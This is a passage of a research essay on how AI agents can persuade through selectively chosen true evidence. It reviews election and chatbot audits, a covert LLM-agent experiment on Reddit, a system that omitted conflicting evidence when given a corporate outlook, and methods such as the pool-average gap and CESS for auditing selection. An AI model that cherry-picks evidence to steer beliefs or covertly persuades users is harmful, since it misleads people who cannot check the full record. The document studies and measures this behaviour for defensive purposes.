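In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the 2024 elections and concluded that people had overestimated generative AI's influence on the results. They argue that politicians' own lies and norm-breaking mattered much more. The version published by the Knight First Amendment Institute gives two reasons to expect AI to have limited influence: mass persuasion is difficult with any tool, and audiences are hard to reach because they have so much else to read and watch. Writing alone in September 2026, after the newer experiments, Simon accepts that chatbots can persuade people but still thinks getting their attention is harder.

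Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, also accepts the experiments, including the one in which AI beat champion debaters. He points out that every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use this technology. If it worked as well in practice as in studies, its effects should be visible, and he finds no evidence of them.

Election results are consistent with this. According to Government Technology, the Alan Turing Institute examined more than 100 national elections held since 2023, identified AI interference in 19, and found no clear sign that results differed significantly from what polls predicted. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that spending on AI-generated advertisements exceeded $187 million in the 2026 midterms, up from about $50,000 in 2024. Republicans sponsored most of the advertisements, yet the Democrats won by a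 landslide, as many polls had predicted. Three China-linked groups of accounts on X drew most of their attention from within their own circles.

These observations are weaker evidence about cherry-picking than about AI propaganda in general. Many of the midterm advertisements showed altered images or scenes too absurd to believe, rather than presenting selected facts in a long conversation. Comparing election results with polls can also miss persuasion. If a chatbot changes someone's mind in September, an October poll will already include the change, so the election result will match the poll.

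#### Effects that might have gone unnoticed

Researchers also have little data on how campaigns use AI. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections* describes a team that had to build its own archive of political AI content, with help from an association of political consultants. Private conversations are harder to collect than advertisements, and covert use can go unnoticed. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses the tactics of language-model agents that University of Zurich researchers secretly used on Reddit in an experiment they later discontinued.

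Campaigns have also only recently begun using conversational agents. Katie Harbath, a political consultant quoted by CBS News, had the impression that campaigns were "still very much in the experimental stage" with AI texting. The 2024 elections are therefore weak evidence of what conversational agents could do once campaigns use them routinely.

These replies explain why an effect might exist undetected, but they are not evidence that it exists. Kalla's experiment largely avoids the detection problem because he knew who had the covert chatbot, and he still found little effect. For now, the sceptics have the better case on background political persuasion. Anthropic's experiment with analysts suggests that the sceptics' conclusion may not extend to people who ask an agent for help with a decision.

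Sadek and Fulde-Hardy report in *Cheap Tricks* (2025) that AI has made influence operations faster and larger. But the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We looked at 78 election deepfakes* points out that generative AI reduces the cost of creating misinformation but not the cost of distributing it.

### Accurate stories with a large audience

Selected facts can have a large effect when there is already a way to distribute them widely. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated how Facebook content affected Americans' willingness to be vaccinated against COVID-19. They compared posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false with unflagged content that still encouraged doubts about the vaccine, such as a factual article about a young, healthy person who died after receiving it. The unflagged content had 46 times the impact, according to Penn Engineering's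 *Reexamining Misinformation*.

The unflagged content was less persuasive per view than the flagged content, but far more people saw it (MIT Sloan, 2024). Its total impact was 46 times as large, so it must have had more than 46 times as many views. Much of it came from mainstream news organisations. An exploratory analysis by Allen and her co-authors suggested that as many as 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen the vaccine-sceptical content.

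News outlets report a death soon after a vaccination but not the millions of uneventful vaccinations, so someone who learns about vaccines from headlines sees a very unrepresentative sample, even though nobody had to plan the selection. Readers needed to know how many people were vaccinated and how many of them would have died in the same period anyway.

The 46-fold figure is an estimate based on a model of persuasion and exposure. Some of the unflagged content may also have contained errors, because fact-checkers never examine most posts. The study did not involve AI, but it is relevant because a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could give a selected fact an equally large audience.

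### Which sources chatbots use

A chatbot with a search tool selects which sources its users see, even when nobody has told it to persuade them. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted between December 2025 and July 2026. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot given that question pointed out the error.

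On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. They left a false story completely unchallenged less often than search engines did. NPR counted a search as a failure if the relevant links on the first page gave only false information. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most. Google objected that the questions were rare in normal use and that many of the "failed" answers contained helpful context.

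That result is broadly in line with a January 2026 audit listed in NewsGuard's *Reports*, in which 11 AI tools repeated false claims on controversial topics more than 28% of the time. Both tests measured only false claims.

Another NewsGuard audit comes closer to measuring selection. Two NewsGuard analysts described it in Politico, and Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes their findings. NewsGuard chose six left-leaning and six right-leaning "pink slime" sites, which are partisan websites that pose as independent local newspapers, and asked seven chatbots about candidates and issues the sites had recently covered.

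The chatbots cited a pink slime site in 48.2% of their 168 answers, and only one answer mentioned that the site was partisan. Each chatbot answered only 24 questions, and the rate ranged from 29.2% (seven answers) for xAI's Grok to 70.8% (17 answers) for OpenAI's ChatGPT. In 7.7% of answers, such sites were the only sources cited in the text. Left-leaning sites appeared three times as often as right-leaning ones, probably because they publish much more. A group can therefore influence what chatbots cite just by publishing more.

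NewsGuard chose topics that these sites had covered, so the rates would be lower for ordinary questions. Few other sources may cover a local race. Citing a partisan site also does not make an answer wrong or one-sided, especially if the answer draws on other sources.

Another audit suggests that checking only for factual errors would miss many of the problems. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36% contained a factual error, so at least 54% failed without one. How serious those failures were depends on Forum AI's standards for bias and sourcing, which reasonable people may dispute.

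None of these audits measured what readers believed afterwards, but *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) measured people's political choices after conversations with a model. The researchers detected no effect when the model discussed an issue in its usual way, but when they told it to argue for one side, it moved people's choices by more than ten percentage points. This suggests that a model's ordinary slant matters less than deliberate instructions, at least in one conversation. An effect too small for that experiment to detect could still add up across a very large number of users.

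### Campaigns and workplace disputes

Campaign texting is a documented case in which the persuader controls the evidence an AI agent can use. Campaigns usually supply this material, such as speeches, press releases and pages from their websites. Tom Carroll, whose company Convos.ai provides such agents, told CBS News that "our agent will only ever discuss that information". The restriction is meant to keep conversations on topic, and it probably reduces invented claims. But if the campaign has already left out everything unfavourable, the agent can give a one-sided account without cherry-picking. In most US states, campaigns don't have to tell voters that they are texting with AI.

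It is unclear how well this works. Vector Political says it trained its agent in deep canvassing, one of the techniques that did worse in the *Science* study than telling a chatbot to be persuasive. The firm's count of 35,000 conversations is evidence that voters reply, but not that any changed their minds.

AI may also be making workplace complaints longer. In *AI #156 Part 2*, Zvi quotes Anna Bond, an employment lawyer at Lewis Silkin, who used to receive grievances about as long as an email. Some are now about 30 pages long, cover many past events and often repeat themselves. Bond suspects that AI is responsible but has not confirmed it, and length alone does not show that anyone cherry-picked evidence.

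Zvi suggests the recipient can use AI to summarize the 30 pages and answer questions about them. A summary would save the employer time but contain only what the employee had chosen to include. To find out what is missing, the employer would have to compare the complaint with its own emails and personnel files. A voter who gets a text from a campaign's agent has no such records to check.

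## Measuring how selective the evidence is

Citation accuracy is the share of a report's citations whose sources support the statements attached to them. It cannot reveal cherry-picking because it does not count the documents the report leaves out. The imagined antidepressant report, with 52 successes and four failures, would have perfect citation accuracy, and so would an honest report on all 105 trials.

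A simple alternative is to check whether an answer contains statements on both sides. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied this test in *DeepTRACE* to AI systems' answers to debate questions. They classed 54.7% of the answers from GPT-5's deep research mode as one-sided, and 94.8% of those from Microsoft Copilot's. The test is easy to run because it requires no knowledge of the evidence store, but an answer can pass with a single opposing sentence. The antidepressant report would pass because it mentions four failures. A faithful answer might fail if nearly all the evidence is on one side.

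### The gap between the report and the pool

A better measure compares the report with the candidate pool. An auditor gives each document in the pool a score from −1 (opposes the conclusion) to +1 (supports it). The pool-average gap is the average score of the documents the agent read or cited, minus the average score of the whole pool.

Suppose a pool holds 40 documents, of which 22 support a claim and 18 oppose it. If each supporting document scores +1 and each opposing one scores −1, the pool's average is (22 − 18)/40, or 0.10, so the evidence is almost evenly divided. A report that cites seven of the supporting documents and one of the opposing ones has an average of (7 − 1)/8, or 0.75, which is 0.65 higher than the pool's.

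Chance can also produce a gap. Eight documents drawn at random from this pool would include at least seven supporting ones about 4% of the time, so a gap of 0.65 in one report is suspicious but not conclusive. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for a large gap in a long report. If failed antidepressant trials score −1, the FDA's record averages 0.01 and the imagined report averages 0.86, a gap of 0.85 across 56 citations.

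An auditor who tests a system on many questions should report both the average gap and the average size of the gaps, ignoring their sign. *Quantifying Political Bias in News Articles*, a 2022 paper on search engines, explains that a lean to one side on one topic cancels a lean to the other side on the next. An assistant that agrees with every user might have a gap of +0.65 for one person and −0.65 for another, which would make the first average zero and the second 0.65. Even an honest agent would score above zero on the second average, since eight random documents from the pool of 40 give a gap of about 0.26 on average, so 0.26 is the right baseline for comparison.

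It also helps to calculate the gap separately for the documents the agent read and those it cited. Suppose the agent in the example read ten documents, eight supporting and two opposing, for an average of 0.60. Then 0.50 of the gap arose while it was searching and 0.15 while it was writing. If it had read the whole pool, the entire gap would have arisen while it was writing.

Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Search Bias*, used a similar subtraction to study Twitter's search results for 25 political queries. They measured the average political leaning of all the tweets that matched a query, then subtracted it from the leaning of the ranked results. When the query was the most popular candidate in either party, the matching tweets leaned, on average, towards the other party. Twitter's ranking reduced that lean for the Democrat and increased it for the Republican.

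Their measure gives more weight to results nearer the top of a list. In a list of five, the first counts for 46% of the total and the last for 4%. An auditor could weight a report's citations in a similar way, so that a failed trial on page 30 counts for less than a successful one in the summary.

### Estimating the pool average from a single search

An auditor has to score every document in the pool to calculate the gap directly. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to estimate the plain average score of a pool fixed beforehand, using only the documents that an agent happened to read. They do not claim that this average represents the whole web or the true answer to the question.

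The first measure is how much an agent's estimate depends on the order of the documents. The agent searches the same pool twice, once with supporting documents ranked first and once with opposing documents first. The difference between the two estimates is the ranking sensitivity, which should be zero because the pool has not changed.

The correction uses a record of how likely the agent was to select each document. Suppose the pool of 40 has 22 supporting documents and 18 opposing ones, and the agent is three times as likely to pick any given supporting document as any given opposing one. In each round, each supporting document then has a 3/84 chance of selection and each opposing document has a 1/84 chance, because 22 × 3 + 18 = 84. The documents it reads will average about 0.57.

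To undo this, the auditor divides each document's score by its chance of selection times the number of documents in the pool. A supporting document then has a weight of 84/(40 × 3), or 0.7, and an opposing one has a weight of 84/40, or 2.1. Supporting documents make up 66/84 of the picks and opposing ones 18/84. The corrected average is therefore 66/84 × 0.7 − 18/84 × 2.1, or 0.10, which is the pool's true average.

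Xiao and colleagues add two refinements. A model predicts every document's score before the search, using only information available at that point, so that unread documents also contribute to the estimate. The correction then applies only to the errors in those predictions. It also allows for early stopping, because an agent that stops when it likes what it has found will miss later documents. The full formula is:

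estimate = *m̄* + (1/*K*) × Σ (*Y* − *m*) / (*N* × *p* × *s*)

*m̄* is the average prediction for the whole pool, *K* is the maximum number of search rounds and *N* is the number of documents. The sum covers the documents the agent read. For each one, *Y* is the actual score, *m* is the predicted score, *p* is the probability that the agent would select it and *s* is the probability that the search would last until the round in which the agent read it.

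The estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor, provided that the logged probabilities are correct and every document has some chance of selection. This is because in any round, a document with a prediction error *e* contributes *e*/(*N* × *p*) with probability *p*, so its expected contribution is *e*/*N*. These expected contributions add up to the average prediction error over the pool, which is what the auditor needs to add to the average prediction.

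An estimate that is right on average can still be far off after a short search. In the example, each document read counts as either +0.7 or −2.1, so an estimate from two or three of them could be far from 0.10. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply only part of the correction, which makes the estimate steadier but brings back some of the predictions' errors. They call this method Causal Evidence Selection Correction, or CESS.

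#### Results on medical reviews and a public agent

One test used 200 questions and 3,169 candidate studies from MS2, a collection of systematic reviews in medicine. Two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo3-7B, searched for four rounds per question. The other test used Open Deep Research, a publicly available agent, on 36 debate topics from the PERSPECTRUM dataset. Xiao and colleagues replaced the agent's search tool with one that covered a fixed set of documents and recorded the selection probabilities. Their main analysis used the first two documents selected. In the table, the error is the average distance from the pool's true average, on the scale from −1 to +1.

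| Estimate of the pool average | Error, medical reviews | Ranking sensitivity, medical reviews | Error, public agent | Ranking sensitivity, public agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the documents read | 0.174 | 0.245 | 0.573 | 0.585 |
| Predictions alone | 0.257 | 0 | 0.240 | 0 |
| CESS | 0.158 | 0.148 | 0.229 | 0.075 |

CESS reduced the error by 9.2% on the medical reviews and by 60.1% with the public agent, compared with averaging the documents read. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because predictions alone, with no information from the search, achieved nearly all of that reduction. On the medical reviews, predictions alone did worse than the simple average, so the improvement there, though small, is better evidence for the method.

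In another test on the debate topics, with up to ten rounds, a much cruder method had an error of 0.243, compared with 0.310 for CESS. This method took the average of the documents read and moved it three-quarters of the way towards the typical average for other questions. CESS was less sensitive to ranking, at 0.161 against 0.239, but an auditor who mainly wanted an accurate pool average would have done better with the crude method.

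An initial ranking can also change the public agent's later queries. Each pair of runs began with the same query, but by the fourth search 63.9% of the pairs had produced different queries.

An auditor who can choose which documents to score may not need CESS, because the random sample of 96 documents described earlier would usually give an average within about 0.2 of the true one, without any logs. CESS is useful when the auditor has the logs but can score only the documents the agent read.

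#### Why a corrected estimate cannot measure the agent's bias

Xiao and colleagues prove that an auditor cannot measure how differently two agents selected evidence by comparing their corrected estimates. Suppose one agent reads documents that average 0.75 and another reads documents from the same pool that average −0.40, a difference of 1.15. A successful correction brings both estimates to 0.10 on average, so the difference between the corrected estimates is zero on average, however differently the agents searched.

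To find out what a search method changed, the auditor has to run the search with and without it. Xiao and colleagues did this for 200 medical questions. They varied whether the agent or a uniform random draw chose the documents, and whether the agent decided when to stop or the search ran for ten rounds. They ran each combination three times with each of two models, for a total of 4,800 runs.

The effect of letting the agent choose the documents was moderately consistent across repetitions (about 0.68, where 1 is perfect consistency). The effect of letting it decide when to stop was hardly consistent (about 0.10). Differences between corrected estimates correlated weakly (0.24 to 0.27) with the directly measured effect of document choice, so they would be a poor substitute for running the searches.

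### When some documents are out of reach

The correction fails if some documents have no chance of selection, perhaps because they are behind a paywall or the search tool never returns them. Weighting cannot recover the scores of documents the agent could never read. The auditor can still calculate the pool's highest and lowest possible averages by assuming first that every unreachable document scores +1, then that every one scores −1.

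If the auditor cannot reach a share *ρ* of the pool and the reachable documents average *θ*, the pool's average lies between (1 − *ρ*)*θ* − *ρ* and (1 − *ρ*)*θ* + *ρ*. With a quarter out of reach and a reachable average of 0.2, the pool's average lies between −0.10 and 0.40, so the auditor cannot tell which side the full evidence favours. But if a report's citations average 0.75, they exceed the pool's average by at least 0.35, so the auditor can still say that the report is more favourable than the pool.

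The antidepressant trials show why the whole interval matters, because taking its midpoint as a best guess would have been a mistake. The 77 trials that journals published average 0.35 when scored by the FDA's verdicts. Someone who knew that 28 trials were missing, but not their results, could say only that the average of all 105 lay between −0.01 and 0.52. The true average is 0.01, almost at the bottom of that interval, because 27 of the 28 missing trials were unfavourable.

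The interval is also wide when an agent always opens the top result. In one of Xiao and colleagues' simulations, a search without randomness could reach only 3.6% of the documents on average. The interval contained the true average in all 16,000 cases, but it covers about 96% of the scale because the search could not reach the remaining documents.

### Checking a report against a list of facts

One can also measure coverage, the share of key facts on an independent list that appear in the report. The tests on medical notes showed that model judges find omissions more easily when they have such a list. Two recent benchmarks build their lists in different ways.

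*DRBench Pro* (2026) arranges the expected facts in a tree of related subjects. It scores breadth (how many lines of research a report covers) separately from depth (how far the report follows each one). Separate scores could expose a report that explores every benefit of a drug in detail but mentions its side effects in one line.

*Don't Stop Early* (2026), which evaluates research reports for sales staff, uses a list of 173 questions. Ninety came from experts' knowledge and company data. A language model produced the other 83 by analysing reports from OpenAI's, Google's and DeerFlow's research agents. Using other agents' reports makes the list longer, but if they all omit the same evidence, it will be missing from the list too.

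Coverage can fall even when the search has found all the evidence. *EJAI* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about the environmental effects of data centres. When the system was assigned the outlook of a corporate executive, it omitted retrieved evidence that conflicted with that outlook, and its coverage fell to 23 of 27 items (85.2%). GPT-6 Astra judged the same answers and found slightly lower coverage, at 81.5%. The test was small, but it isolates the writing stage because the model already had the evidence.

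A low coverage score can mean that a report is short or that it is one-sided, so the auditor should calculate coverage separately for favourable and unfavourable evidence. An honest short report would have low coverage of both. The antidepressant report covers 52 of the 53 positive trials (98%) but only four of the 52 other trials (8%).

Researchers who study selective citation make a similar calculation. *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water*, a study of research on swimming and childhood asthma, divides the number of citations an article received by the number it could have received from later articles. One article received 11 of a possible 12 citations (92%), while another received 26, or 76% of its possible total. Measures of AI agents' selectivity need the same adjustment, because an agent cannot cite a trial that appeared after it searched.

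Citation counts can also show which evidence a whole field overlooks. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a network of 72 papers related to surgery to remove cancer that has spread to the lungs. Papers by supporters of the operation cited one another heavily, but an article that questioned its effectiveness received only two citations. An agent that chose sources by citation count would reproduce this imbalance.

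### Earlier tools for trend lines and news reports

Computer scientists developed measures of cherry-picking for numerical data before deep research agents existed. *On Detecting Cherry-picked Trendlines* (Asudeh, Jagadish and colleagues, 2020) studied claims that compare two points in time. In one example, Ann Arbor, Michigan, was colder on 18 August 2012 (58°F) than on 15 March (66°F). Someone could use these two accurate readings to argue that summer was colder than winter.

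One way to measure selectivity is to take all the reasonable pairs of dates that someone could have chosen and calculate the share that support the claim. Nagafuchi, Lin and colleagues (2020) used this method in *MithraDetective* and found that only 0.1% of pairs supported the claim that summers in Detroit were colder than winters. Their software can also suggest a better-supported statement, in this case that winters were colder by about 1.6 to 41.6 degrees, which was true of 99.5% of pairs.

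The same calculation would work for an agent that runs many analyses and reports one. If 90 of its 100 analyses support the conclusion, it matters little which one the agent reports, but if only three do, the reader should know. As with trend lines, someone has to decide which alternatives are reasonable. Asudeh and colleagues leave this to an expert when the claim doesn't make it clear. For example, Rudy Giuliani claimed that adoptions in New York City rose by 65% to 70% when he was mayor. He was comparing 1996–2001 with 1990–1995, although he took office in 1994, and an expert would have to decide which other periods to allow.

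Selectivity is harder to measure in news reports because they have no table of numbers from which to generate alternatives. *On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting* (Jaradat, Zhang and Li, 2024) instead combines several outlets' accounts of the same event. A language model identifies the important statements, and the software lists those missing from each article.

To train and test the model, ten people rated the importance of statements about 82 controversial events. The best model classified about 90% of the test statements correctly. A smaller model was right 62% of the time when given only the statement and 85% when also given 100 words of a Reuters article about the event.

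It is less clear that the complete method detects cherry-picking. Jaradat and colleagues applied it to 2,453 other events and compared each outlet's average number of missing statements with two published ratings of its political bias. The correlations were 0.28 and 0.32, and neither was statistically significant. The ratings also reflect other kinds of bias, such as loaded language, so even a perfect detector might not match them closely. An article could omit a statement only because it is short, and the comparison excludes any fact that every outlet ignores.

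### Disputes over the candidate pool

All these measures depend on choices that a persuader could dispute or exploit. The table shows how some of these choices change the result in the example with 40 documents and eight citations.

| How the auditor counts the documents | Pool average | Report average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each document counts once | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| The pool omits ten of the opposing documents that the report did not cite | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
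| Supporting documents count three times because they are stronger | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| Opposing documents count three times because they are stronger | −0.42 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| Twelve supporting documents, five of them cited, describe one trial and count as one | −0.24 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

The report is more favourable than the pool in every row, but the gap ranges from 0.28 to 0.82. A persuader who chooses the pool or the weights can therefore make the report look much fairer. The best protection is to settle both before anyone sees the report. Where experts disagree about the pool, each side could nominate documents, and the auditor could publish the gap for every reasonable version, since a gap that stays large in all of them is hard to dismiss.

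A system that deliberately balances its sources can still give a one-sided answer if the pool it draws from is incomplete. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) tests a defence that fills quotas of favourable, opposing and neutral documents on a question. In ten of 420 cases, the defence could not fill its quotas because the top 50 search results contained no neutral document. On whether pharmacies should sell birth control without a prescription, it used another favourable document instead, and the answer remained one-sided.

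Xiao and colleagues count every document equally in their tests but say that an auditor could weight documents by quality, using weights set in advance. The weights should depend on a study's methods and not its result, because an auditor who favours certain results is also cherry-picking.

The gap depends on how each study is scored, which can be disputed. For the medical reviews, Xiao and colleagues score a study as the probability that it found a significant increase minus the probability that it found a significant decrease, so a trial that found no difference scores about 0. If failed antidepressant trials score 0 instead of −1, the imagined report's gap falls from 0.85 to 0.42. Two gaps are therefore comparable only if they come from the same scoring rule.

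An auditor also needs a rule for duplicates. Repeated news coverage of one trial should usually count once, but a second analysis of the same patients may add new evidence. Counting duplicates separately also lets a persuader alter the pool. If a network of partisan sites publishes hundreds of similar articles, the pool's average rises, and a report that cites them will appear to represent the available evidence. The gap measures only selection from the pool, so the auditor also has to check how the documents got there.

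#### When the search logs are secret

Companies seldom publish their agents' search logs, and a persuader with something to hide has a strong reason to withhold them. Without logs, an outsider can still calculate the gap for cited documents, which requires only the report and the pool, but cannot tell whether the agent never found the contrary documents or read them and left them out. The outsider also cannot apply the CESS correction without estimating the selection probabilities. In one of Xiao and colleagues' simulations, probabilities estimated from visible features of the ranking worked about as well as the exact ones, but a real agent's choices may depend on things outsiders cannot see.

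Even a genuine log may mislead readers, because a persuader could run an agent a hundred times and publish only the most favourable report and its log. To prevent this, an independent party would have to record every run as it happened.

If outsiders can use the agent, they can test it without the persuader's logs. They could connect it to their own search tool, as Xiao and colleagues did, and watch which documents it opens. They could also give it a pool of documents, then the same pool with every finding reversed. An agent that selects documents for their quality should cite mostly the same ones both times, whereas one that cherry-picks for a fixed conclusion will drop many of those it cited the first time.

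## Measuring the effect on beliefs

The pool-average gap measures how selective a report is, but readers may ignore even a very selective report. To find out how much a report influenced readers, researchers have to measure what they think or do after reading it. Existing studies use six main measures.

### Six common measures

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift | Average change in rating among people who met the persuader, minus the average change in the active control group | Whether many people moved a little or a few moved a lot |
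| Persuasion rate | Extra share of people who support the claim, divided by the share the message reached and by the share who would not have supported it anyway | Changes of opinion that stop short of a yes |
| Change in accuracy | Share of answers that are right afterwards, minus the share right before | Whether people had good reasons for a right answer |
| Change in confidence | Average certainty afterwards, minus average certainty before | Whether the evidence justified the change |
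| Behaviour | Share of people who sign, donate or buy, minus the share in the control group | Why they did it |
| Persistence | Effect at a later date, divided by the immediate effect | Decisions people made before the effect faded |

Hackenburg and colleagues report the average shift against an active control. Costello and colleagues left out the control group because earlier studies with the same method had found almost no change among people who talked to an AI about something unrelated. That saved money, but it relies on the new participants' answers being equally stable without the treatment. An average doesn't show how the change is distributed. It is 20 points if every participant moves 20, but also if half move 40 and the rest don't move at all.

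The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan introduced the persuasion rate in a 2007 paper on Fox News. It estimates how many people a message won over, out of those it reached who did not already agree:

persuasion rate = (*T* − *C*) / (*E* × (1 − *S*))

*T* and *C* are the shares of people who support the claim in the treated and control groups. *E* is the difference between the groups in the share who received the message, and *S* is the share who would support the claim without the message. In the experiments with expert persuaders, 48% of people who had opposed a position supported it after talking to AI. Some of them might have changed their answer anyway, so 48% is not a persuasion rate. If 10% of opponents in a control group had also switched to supporting the position, the persuasion rate would be (48 − 10)/(100 − 10), or 42%.

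The term *E* matters more outside the laboratory. Suppose 1.2% of the people who receive a campaign's texts reply, and support among all recipients rises from 40% to 40.1%. The persuasion rate is 0.001/(0.012 × 0.6), or about 14%, assuming that a text has no effect on people who don't reply. The rate also depends on where the researchers draw the line between yes and no. If the line is at 50, someone who moves from 49 to 51 counts as persuaded, but someone who moves from 10 to 49 does not.

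*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses a similar measure. It counts a "belief flip" when someone crosses the midpoint of a 0–100 scale to the side the model argued for, and "belief strengthening" when someone already on that side, or exactly at the midpoint, moves further in that direction. It reports both as odds ratios, which can look larger than the changes they describe. If 30% of people flip in one group and 20% in another, the odds are 0.43 and 0.25 and the odds ratio is 1.7, although only ten more people in every hundred changed sides.

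Change in accuracy is a useful measure when a question has a known answer. If people answer with probabilities, researchers can calculate error as the squared distance from the truth, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. A person who moves from 50% to 70% on a true claim reduces this error from 0.25 to 0.09. A cherry-picked summary that caused this shift would score as well as a fair one, even if the persuader was on the right side only by luck.

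Researchers need to ask about confidence separately, because a rating of 50 can mean that the evidence is evenly divided or that the person has no idea. When the right answers are known, researchers can also measure overconfidence by subtracting the share of right answers from average confidence. People who are 90% confident and right 60% of the time are overconfident by 30 points. Selected evidence may affect confidence more than opinion. A patient who already thinks antidepressants work could read the imagined report, with its 52 successes, and become much surer without changing her mind.

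Behaviour does not reliably follow belief. Akbulut and colleagues gave participants two ways to act in each of three areas, and compared people who had talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro with people who had read a set of cards. On public policy, the model made people more willing to sign a petition but had no detectable effect on donations. On finance, it made them more willing to invest a bonus but not to consult an adviser. On health, it had no detectable effect on either behaviour, though one version of the model produced more belief flips. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), a study of talking avatars and environmental attitudes, also warns that effects on beliefs, intentions and behaviour are not interchangeable.

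Persistence is the share of the initial effect that remains at follow-up, and it was about 15% for the AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up. Even an effect that mostly fades could do harm if the person voted or had an operation the day after the conversation.

### Informed or misled

A doctor who explains a good treatment well will strengthen her patients' belief in it, persuade some doubters, and make her patients more accurate and more confident. Some will start the treatment, and some will still believe in it a year later. A skilled cherry-picker promoting the same treatment could get the same results on all six measures. If the treatment is bad, a loss of accuracy would expose the cherry-picking, but only if somebody already knows that the treatment is bad.

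What these measures lack is a comparison with the full-record belief. The selection error, as this section will call it, is:

selection error = belief after the selected evidence − full-record belief

Suppose people start at 50, selected evidence moves them to 70, and the whole record would have moved them to 52. The record supports two points of that 20-point shift, and the other 18 come from selection. The table compares this case with others that start at 50.

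| Belief after selected evidence | Full-record belief | Shift | Selection error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 52 | 20 | 18 |
| 70 | 70 | 20 | 0 |
| 70 | 80 | 20 | −10 |
| 50 | 20 | 0 | 30 |

In the second case, the persuader chose evidence that favoured one side but left readers where the whole record would have left them. In the third, the selected evidence persuaded people less than the whole record would have. The last case is the most worrying for anyone who relies on the average shift. A company whose product has just failed several trials may want its customers' opinions to stay the same. If its report leaves out the failures and nobody's opinion changes, an ordinary persuasion experiment will record no effect, even though readers are 30 points more favourable than they should be.

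People can read the evidence for the first time only once, so researchers have to estimate the selection error by comparing groups. If the pool is small, the comparison group can read all of it. If the pool is large, the comparison group can read a fair report of the same length, based on documents drawn at random. A random sample of ten documents has the same balance as the pool on average, but it justifies less certainty than the whole pool, so its readers may stay closer to their initial beliefs.

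The selection error, like the pool-average gap, depends on the choice of pool. The pool's average score cannot replace the full-record belief, because ten strong trials and ten anecdotes could have the same average. An average of 0.10 on a scale from −1 to +1 therefore does not mean that people should give the claim a 55% probability.

Costello and colleagues' study allows a rough version of the comparison. A model with web search rated the conspiracy theories participants had chosen, and classed 91% as false and 2% as true. Most of the increases in belief therefore probably moved participants away from the full-record belief. The ratings do not show by how many points, because they do not estimate what a person would believe after reading everything about a theory.

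### A proposed experiment

The following design is a proposal that combines existing methods to measure the selection error.

The researchers would choose about 40 factual claims and assemble a fixed pool of 1,000 documents for each. Few claims have been tested in that many trials, so the pools could also include news articles, case reports and separate results from the same trial. Specialists would assess how well each pool supports its claim, using rules they had published in advance.

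An AI agent would then receive a claim, a randomly assigned side to argue for, and an instruction to make only true statements. It would search the pool and write a 1,000-word report citing ten documents. Independent checkers would correct any false or overstated sentences before anyone else read the report. For comparison, the same agent would write a fair report of the same length from ten documents drawn at random. Both reports would use the same neutral tone, so they would differ only in their evidence.

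*Just the Facts* (2026) studied how AI conversations reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Telling the AI to be as brief as possible cut its side of the conversation from 1,226 words to 588 and its claims by about a third, to 17.7, without a detectable loss of persuasion. Telling it not to use evidence or counterarguments greatly reduced its effect. So the proposed experiment should match the number of facts at least as carefully as the number of words.

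The experiment would vary four things:

| What varies | Settings |
|---|---|
| Size of the evidence store | 20 documents, or 1,000 |
| Evidence in the report | Selected for the assigned side, or drawn at random |
| Checking | None, or four hours with the whole store, a search tool and an AI assistant |
| Reader | A layperson, or someone trained in the subject |

The smaller store would be a sample of the larger one with the same proportion of supporting documents, so the agent would have far less to choose from but the balance of evidence would stay the same. The agent would sometimes fail to find ten documents for its side, and the researchers should report how often. If agents failed for most of the assigned conclusions even with 1,000 documents, the claim that AI can argue for almost any conclusion would be wrong, whatever readers thought of the remaining reports.

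Participants would rate the claim before and after reading the report. Those in the checking groups would then learn that the writer might have been selective, and would rate the claim a third time after their four hours of checking. Some participants who don't check should also receive a warning, because suspicion alone might change their answers. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) provides a method. It randomly assigned people to see a general warning or none before they talked to a persuasive model, and in one study it also gave a third group information about the model's motives.

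#### Results that would settle the question

The most important comparison is between two groups who read a report and then spend four hours checking. One group reads a selected report from the large store, and the other reads a fair report. Because the second group starts with a fair report and has full access to the pool, its final rating is a good estimate of the full-record belief. The difference between the two groups' final ratings is the selection error that remains after checking.

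A reasonable rule would be that selected evidence has overwhelmed people's judgement if an average error of at least ten points remains across the 40 claims. In the earlier example, people who started at 50 and should have ended at 52 would still be at 62 or above after an afternoon's work. The error should also appear for most of the claims and for both assigned sides. It should be larger for the store of 1,000 documents than for the store of 20, because otherwise the size of the store would not be the cause.

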